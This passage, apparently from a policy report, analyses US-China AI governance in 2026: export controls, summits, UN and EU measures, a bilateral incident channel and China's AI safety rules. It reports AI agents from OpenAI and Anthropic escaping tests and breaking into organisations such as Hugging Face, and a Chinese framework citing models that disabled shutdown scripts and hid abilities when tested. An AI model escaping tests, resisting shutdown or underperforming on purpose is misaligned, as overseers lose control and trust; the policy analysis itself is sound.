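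The evidence that the controls harm cooperation is mixed. Beijing first banned mineral sales to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for wider chip controls. But three days after the November 2026 rule came out, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, and both sides promised closer cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Even if little comes of that promise, the meeting shows that a new chip control doesn't automatically end talks, especially when Beijing hopes to prevent another.

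### What a delay is worth

Delay alone prevents some harm because a dangerous model exists for less time. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where one bloc is careful and the other isn't, delaying the careless bloc by 20 months cuts the ten-year risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%. If the careful bloc also uses the time to build defences that stop half the catastrophes the careless bloc would otherwise cause, the risk falls to 10%, so in this example the preparation reduces the risk more than the delay itself does.

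People could check whether anyone is using the delay that export controls create. The delay has done some good if software makers and hospitals fix known flaws in their systems faster than they did before the best American models could exploit them. It has also done some good if governments make DNA companies screen their orders before a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. American developers could show that they are using their lead by testing new models for longer before release.

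The evidence from 2026 is not very encouraging. In April, Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability gave defenders several months' warning of what Chinese models might soon do. Yet by October, GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's published fixes into working Firefox attacks before users received the fixes. Either the head start was too short for Mozilla to close that gap, or Mozilla did not use it to do so.

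Washington could also have used its control over chips as a bargaining tool. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could buy advanced chips again once it met shared safety standards. The January 2026 rule allowed H200 sales to China on conditions that protected American customers and screened for unauthorised users. The conditions did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, so a careless Chinese developer could still have qualified.

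## What governments have tried with China and without it

Besides export controls, governments have since 2023 tried summits, a UN process, direct talks between the United States and China and, in Europe, a law that covers foreign companies. China took part in only some of these, which allows a rough comparison of results with and without it. The comparison is rough partly because the larger meetings often covered broader and easier subjects, so a weak text may reflect the topic more than who attended.

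### Four summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration warning that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no obligations on them. Its most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a regular research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China also named an expert to the report's advisory panel.

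The most practical and important step at Bletchley came on the second day, in a smaller meeting without China. A group of mostly allied governments and leading American and European companies agreed, again voluntarily, that governments should help test new models before and after release. China's presence on the first day hadn't stopped the others from going further, though some opponents of the invitation had feared it would.

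China also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, in which 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies, including Beijing-based Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), separately promised to publish how they would measure such risks and when they would hold a model back.

The Seoul promises give limited evidence of whether signing changes how a company behaves. Z.ai, which signed, got a slightly better grade from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026 than DeepSeek, which did not. But xAI and Mistral also signed, and both got an F, the same as DeepSeek. Even at Z.ai the promise may have changed nothing, since companies that are already fairly careful are more willing to sign.

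At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China was one of about 60 countries that signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, while Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The statement contained little about dangerous models, so China gave up almost nothing by signing it.

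More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI.

Over four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the texts dealt less and less with high-risk models. China probably didn't cause this change, although it looks like the trade-off between breadth and content that critics of the 2023 invitation expected. France and India wanted to talk about investment and development, and American policy changed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

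### The United Nations

China and the United States have each put forward a non-binding UN resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024, and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build up their own AI, that July.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence on civilian AI and doesn't prescribe policy. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. An American official had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

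In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the UN could do much more even with American support. The UN generally can't override governments on technology, and it lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with developers. These weaknesses may be part of its appeal to Beijing. China gets a forum where developing countries have most of the votes and no UN inspector can ask to see a Chinese company's training records.

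### The G7 and the safety institutes

The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI two days before the Bletchley summit. In it, they ask companies to test their models, protect the weights and report incidents. Since 2025, companies have been able to report their progress through the OECD. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did so in the first round, but none of the leading Chinese developers did.

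The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no authority over any developer. China isn't a member, although it set up its own safety association in 2025.

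The institutes don't need China's membership to test Chinese models. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 within days of its release, and anyone with enough chips can examine an open-weight model. But the institutes couldn't make Moonshot fix anything before it published the weights. Foreign test results may have encouraged the company to filter the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the threat of American sanctions or its own worries about the model may have too.

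### A European law with foreign reach

The EU's AI Act is the only measure here that can legally bind a Chinese developer without Beijing's agreement. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", who have to test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the weights doesn't exempt them. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

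A model counts as having systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × (parameters used on each token) × (tokens in the training text)

For DeepSeek's V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, but it has to notice the model and justify designating it. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below the threshold unless the Commission lowers it.

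Europe's best-known actions against Chinese AI have so far relied on privacy law. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and that June Berlin's commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful. Both cases were about where users' data went, not dangerous abilities, and neither affected people who had downloaded the weights. As of December 2026, the Commission had held its strongest powers under the AI Act for only four months, so the law's effect on Chinese developers was still largely untested.

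A developer can also avoid the Act by giving up the European market. Tencent's licence for several of its open-weight Hunyuan models excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. The exclusion probably limits Tencent's legal exposure, but it doesn't make the models safer or stop criminals from downloading and using them.

The law has more influence over a company that wants European customers, because the company would have to test its model and would have little reason to maintain an untested version for other markets. European rules might then make Chinese models safer in Malaysia or Brazil too. This depends on how much the European market is worth to the company and on whether the Commission is willing to order a popular, cheap model off the market.

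### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Diplomats and White House staff ran the American side, and a regional department of the foreign ministry ran the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The two governments did not hold a second round before the American administration changed.

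In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by mid-2026. Two months before the Lima meeting, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul supported a blueprint on military AI that included much the same point, but China declined to endorse it. Beijing may therefore find it easier to agree to a limit directly with Washington than at a conference of mostly American allies.

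Nobody can check whether the two governments are keeping the Lima pledge. But both have a reason to keep it even without inspections, since neither gains from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi took up the subject again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came to lead it for the United States.

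Even after the summer's runaway agents, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) advised low expectations for the September summit because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models. It argued that they should still begin building the channels they would need later.

The US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

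The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September. The two countries would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry described the talks and the channel similarly but kept the term "artificial intelligence". A few days later, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

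### How an incident channel might work

If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would see an attack from American computers without knowing whether anyone had ordered it. Washington could call quickly to explain the accident and share technical details that would help the engineers stop it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an article in which Christopher LaRoche called a hotline for this sort of case a step in the right direction. He added that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that an attack was not deliberate.

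The U.S. and Chinese governments haven't published enough to show whether the channel could do this. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither has explained which incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to disclose. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

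A government can't warn anyone about an escape it hasn't heard of, so the channel also needs companies on both sides to monitor their agents and report escapes to their own governments quickly. If the victim in July had been a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing until OpenAI confirmed its role days later.

Governments have a more detailed arrangement for nuclear accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification, which China has joined. If an accident could send radiation across a border, the country responsible must promptly report the accident's time, place and nature. A comparable AI agreement would have to name the events that countries must report, and these are harder to define than a release of radiation.

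Chinese officials seem to have recognised the problem. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported after the September talks that time had been short and the two sides had left the specifics for November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that they could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also proposed giving more countries a say. This was a well-sourced wish list rather than an agreed agenda, but it is more specific than anything either government has announced.

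### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

The date of the next round was uncertain for some weeks after the summit. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn. Her answer suggests that He Lifeng's trade team, not the foreign ministry, was running the dialogue.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the new AI dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

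Sharing test methods would be a modest but useful result. If both countries measured models' hacking ability in the same way, for instance, they could at least agree on which models were dangerous. Sharing methods would not require any developer to run the tests or act on the results.

A China Daily editorial replied two days later that Washington was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. On 16 November the United States announced its limits on remote access to chips. Three days later the presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

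CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reported that Trump promised the forum he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

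Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", but didn't say what they would be or when negotiations would take place. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

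Trump's statements can be reconciled. He rejects rules written by many countries together but is open to a deal between two leaders. Such a deal would cover the countries that build most of the leading models, which is what Garfinkel and Heim's argument mainly requires, but it would leave out the states that might suffer most from those models. For example, a Malaysian ministry under attack from a DeepSeek agent would have no place in the talks and perhaps no access to the warnings.

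### Human control of military decisions

Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

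VOA reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. So the only public account of a Chinese promise on this point comes from an American minister. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

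Bessent doesn't specify how much human involvement he means. A human is involved if a general approves an operation in the morning and lets drones pick their targets for the rest of the day, and also if an officer has to confirm each strike. He also doesn't define "major", and the incident that starts a war may look minor at the time.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An army could then violate the spirit of the agreement even with a human involved in every decision.

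The understanding is broader on paper than the Lima pledge because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but it is weaker in practice. Both governments published the Lima pledge, and a nuclear launch is a rare and well-defined event, while modern armies already use AI every day to sort intelligence and identify targets. The understanding also does little about careless companies, since a developer could release a dangerous open-weight model without affecting any military decision.

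In the same interview, Bessent blamed AI attacks on Chinese models and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. But over the summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations. If the American side of the dialogue sees only Chinese models as dangerous, it will probably offer Beijing fewer commitments about American ones.

### The November round and the G20

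United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that round took place. In a 24 November article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, the Peking University legal scholar Abiri wrote about it as still to come. He argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was no substitute for the dialogue, because presidents can't settle reporting deadlines or definitions in an hour.

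Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. It would be their fourth meeting since May, according to an Associated Press report in Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) predicted that trade disputes and the guest list would dominate. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that the United States had cut back the formal agenda by July, and that officials were describing the summit as a backdrop for the two presidents' meeting.

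The G20 seems likely to add, at most, some detail on AI about the "joint guardrails" or the incident channel. A rule for all twenty members would contradict what Trump promised in Shenzhen. The trade truce between the US and China runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Since the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a new tariff fight could interrupt both.

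### Why the talks have produced so little

Chatham House's explanation is that neither power wants an agreement that others can enforce. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to let an international body do so. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present, and that better-designed summits won't change this.

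They think a crisis might lead to international rules on AI. The Chernobyl disaster led to new nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international standards for banks. But they warn that a crisis can also produce a disjointed response, as COVID-19 did. They want governments to prepare treaty texts, emergency contacts and technical tools in advance, because leaders in a crisis tend to use whatever already exists.

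Wilkinson and colleagues published this in March 2026, and events over the next few months partly tested it. Agents broke into companies and a government website, and by September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, but neither had accepted a binding rule. The harm may have been too small to persuade them. Relying on a larger shock would be dangerous, however, because the crisis that persuades governments might be an epidemic or an irreversible open-weight release.

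Asia Society stresses a more practical obstacle, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". On both sides, the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the people who have the authority to give orders about it.

The American testing body, CAISI, has the most expertise but depends on voluntary agreements with developers and can't block a release. It is also politically exposed. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. An executive order in June created a voluntary, classified review of models with strong hacking abilities, which encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Several agencies want to run it. The National Security Agency has plenty of authority and technical skill, but an intelligence service is an awkward partner for talks with China.

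Several Chinese agencies have a role in AI governance, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the security services. Asia Society finds that none of them is clearly in charge of assessing the risks of frontier models. An American negotiator who wanted to compare test results might therefore not know which agency to contact.

Asia Society blames the collapse of the Geneva talks mainly on this gap, because generalist diplomats ran them. The change of president is a simpler explanation. But CAISI survived that change, with a new name and mission, while the diplomatic channel did not. This suggests that a technical body with regular work is harder to abolish than a series of meetings.

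The two explanations imply different next steps. If Chatham House is right, better agencies will achieve little until the leaders want rules, whereas if Asia Society is right, the leaders' goodwill in Shenzhen will fade because nobody is responsible for acting on it. The record fits both explanations. Washington plainly doesn't want international rules. It did want an incident channel, but two months after the summit the channel still had no public definition of an incident.

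Asia Society expects the work to take at least one or two years and to produce several narrow arrangements instead of one treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society considers biological, radiological and nuclear misuse the most promising place to start, because neither country wants AI to help terrorists or smaller states with such weapons. Hacking is more delicate, since each government spies on the other and would have to discuss skills it uses itself.

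### Does the record favour inclusion?

| Venue | China | United States | Who is legally bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Nobody |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Nobody |
| Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Nobody |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Refused | Nobody |
| UN panel and dialogue, from 2025 | Supports | Opposes | Nobody |
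| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nobody |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | No published duties |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Not a member | Member | Nobody |
| Network of safety institutes, from 2024 | Not a member | Member | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, in force from 2024 | No part in it | No part in it | Companies that sell in the EU |

China's absence can't explain why the G7 code and the institute network are weak. Supporters of inclusion can correctly point out that neither binds Chinese developers, but neither binds American developers either, and the American government, which took part in both, didn't want anything stronger.

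The opposite reading, that China's presence achieves little, has better support in the table, because China joined most of the venues and none of those produced a legal duty. But no venue has yet combined Chinese participation with binding rules, so the record can't show what would happen if one did. The two readings are also compatible, since Chinese participation may be necessary for rules that prevent the harm but far from sufficient as long as Washington also refuses binding rules.

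Later events weaken two of the arguments for inviting China to the first summit in 2023. China has had a place at every summit since, so the first was not the only chance to involve it. Helping with the drafting also did not secure China's lasting support. China helped write the Bletchley declaration, but six months later it declined to sign the ministers' statement that built on it. The United States, a founder of the summits, similarly refused to sign in Paris.

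There is also little sign that the Bletchley summit led to the incident channel. The channel came out of trade talks, after a summer in which both governments had seen what an escape by American AI agents looks like.

The record partly supports proceeding without China. A group of countries passed the one binding law without waiting for the United States or China, and it covers companies from both. Its weakness is that it protects a market, so it gives a Chinese developer little reason to comply unless the developer wants customers there. Not all of the countries with the most to fear from an open-weight model without safeguards have markets valuable enough to influence a Chinese developer.

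The two governments may come closest to agreement on incident reporting. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, prominent Chinese experts rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came before everything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But the experts favoured cooperating with the United States on safety, and one of them, Gong Ke, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Bessent also wants each side to warn the other promptly. The governments could agree to that without slowing their companies down, though they would have to make them report incidents.

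## What China's own rules require and whether an agreement could be checked

Chinese companies must already report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, so extending that duty to runaway AI agents would be a fairly small step. The law requires much less of them before an incident. Most of what Beijing has published about the dangers of frontier models is nonbinding guidance, and officials wrote the main binding rules with public chatbots in mind.

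### What the law requires

Those binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover any company that offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China.

Such a company has to get its training data lawfully, get consent for any personal information in it, and give clear instructions to the people who label it. If its service could influence public opinion, as any popular chatbot could, it must also file its algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. If the service produces illegal output, the company has to remove it, correct the model and report the problem. Officials can inspect the training data and algorithms. This lets them examine how a company trained a model even though the rules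 are about services, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express.

The security assessment mostly covers banned political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the details in 2024, and most of them are now in a national standard. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. TC260 also told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these, so a model could pass the assessment and still write attack code for anyone who asked.

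The CAC can hold a product back. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished the Interim Measures, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If Beijing wanted hacking ability to count in the assessment, it could enforce that through the existing procedure.

### What the guidance adds

TC260 deals with frontier risks much more directly in its guidance. It released a third edition of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's direction, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

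The 2024 edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* treated loss of control as a distant possibility, in which a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. The 2025 edition added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that reportedly disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities after recognising a test, or broke out of a test and into real systems. It also warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads.

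TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. Its list of dangers is broader than most Western ones and includes foreign export controls, which it counts as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. TC260 still makes promoting AI innovation the top priority.

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that the framework isn't mandatory law but is a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). That gives it some force, since a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has reason to please the CAC. But a foreign government can't tell from the text which parts a company will have to follow.

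Several other documents deal with frontier risks, and their legal force varies:

| Document | Force | What it means for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Filing, security assessment and data duties for public services |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Binding | A clause on AI, but no new duties |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents |
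| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Check safety during training, among much else |
| Guides to deploying and developing agents, July and September 2026 | Guidance, the second still a draft in September | Secure set-up of agents |
| Standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished | Still in drafting in September 2026 |

*AI Safety in China #23* reported that the change to the Cybersecurity Law created no new requirements. The agent standard could be the most important item in the table, because it would turn some of this advice into law. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world.

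Framework 3.0 gives some idea of what such a standard might contain. According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, one of its appendices recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, having a person approve high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when its work is over. Measures like these could limit the damage from a runaway agent, but they would not stop criminals from downloading a model and setting up their own agents without them.

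A binding duty to test models would also need testers. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that China still had to build up regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### Models that escape the binding rules

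The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without filing anything. The gap is serious because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. A Chinese developer running a similar test would still have to obey laws against hacking, but the Measures would not require it to assess the model first.

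A model that a company offers only to customers abroad is exempt too, so a Malaysian customer may get less protection from Beijing's rules than a Chinese customer of the same company.

The rules are less clear for open-weight models. Zhao thinks that publishing the weights alone may not count as providing a service to the public. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot also run services in China, which the Measures cover, but officials in Beijing can't supervise the copies that people run elsewhere. The guidance applies to developers more generally, including those who release open-weight models, but it isn't legally binding.

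Beijing may close part of the gap for its own reasons. From June 2026, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models within China. In late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described China's new AI export controls as "not the end of open weight". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also suggests that Beijing may sort open models into tiers and regulate the riskier ones more strictly.

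Such controls could protect other countries even if Beijing adopted them only to keep valuable technology from rivals. But that protection would be unreliable, because a model can be dangerous without being commercially valuable.

Chinese companies also have strong reasons to keep publishing weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that doing so earns goodwill abroad and attracts investors, talent and customers for Chinese cloud services. It adds that companies short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next model. Publishing the weights lets users run the model on their own chips, so American chip controls may encourage the type of release that other states find hardest to contain.

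### A safety institute that doesn't test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's official counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains its origins, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

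The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Some of them had argued for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Foreign contacts helped them, and Singer and colleagues think the presence of senior Chinese experts at Bletchley made the subject more respectable in China.

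This lends some support to the decision to invite China in 2023. The invitation seems to have strengthened the people in China who want rules on dangerous abilities, though it didn't produce such rules.

Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing frontier models. By using a network, the Communist Party avoided choosing one institution to lead and kept its options open. The Party also gained a voice in foreign discussions without imposing binding requirements on Chinese developers. The association's exact relationship with the government was unclear, though its leaders credibly claimed official support.

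There is little public sign that this has changed. Some of its members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models under their own names, but Wang's remarks suggest that regular official testing was still lacking in September 2026. Beijing has meanwhile promoted another body for its diplomacy, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It aims mainly to help developing countries catch up in AI, and 29 countries became founding members in July 2026.

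A foreign institute that finds a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model has people in China to talk to, but none of them can order the developer to fix it.

### Growing concern and what it has changed

Chinese experts worried about catastrophic AI well before the accidents of 2026. In 2024 Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries and found that some in each country feared systems that escape human control. Their collection shows that the concern existed, but not how common it was or whether it affected policy.

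The concern has since reached higher levels of government. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first session devoted to AI since 2018, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. That October, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing official attention to the abuse of open-source models and to loss of control. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their tests and attack real systems. Concordia AI reported the same month that the regulator had also flagged biological risks.

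AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That judgement looks too relaxed after the summer of 2026, and framework 3.0 suggests that officials no longer hold it. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Garfinkel and Heim describe the same fear with the countries reversed.

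Chinese officials have been cool towards American calls to slow down. On 14 September Reuters asked the foreign ministry about these calls and about a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Zhao points out that the spokesman was responding to the framing and took no position on slowing down. Amodei had combined his proposal with blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation, so Beijing could easily see it as a plan to preserve the American lead.

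The next day the ministry was more accommodating. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He wanted the main role to go to the United Nations, the venue the US government likes least.

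Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, argued in late 2025 that Chinese safety rhetoric goes well beyond actual practice and serves partly to make the world trust Chinese AI. An official expert's commentary on the 2025 framework gives his view some support, describing international trust as a foundation for Chinese AI "to expand globally". Colville also notes that the State Council wanted AI to spread through 70% of the economy and society within two years, and that provinces have often ignored safety rules to meet such targets.

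His most pointed question is why companies under such close regulation make models that are so easy to jailbreak. The content of the official tests largely explains this. A company that must show that its chatbot avoids banned political content will put its effort there, and the CAC doesn't require the same proof about hacking or weapons. Weak safeguards therefore show that Chinese regulation has had other aims, not that it is a sham.

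Colville also wrote that Beijing could not turn back from open release, because it had made open-source AI part of its national strategy. That now looks too strong, since in 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and officials began working on export controls for models. But the companies apparently chose the first two measures themselves, and Beijing allowed the release of powerful models such as Kimi K3. His criticism holds for the binding rules, which still don't limit dangerous abilities.

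Some Chinese specialists say much the same. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of Fangcun AI, complained that safety researchers mostly look for faults after a company has built a system, according to Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*.

### Promises about open release

If Beijing adopted limits on dangerous AI capabilities, other states would want to know whether developers were following them. The difficulty of checking would depend on what Beijing had promised.

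A promise to test open-weight models before release is among the easiest to check. Foreign institutes can download a model once it is released and test whether its behavior matches the developer's results, but by then nobody can recall the weights.

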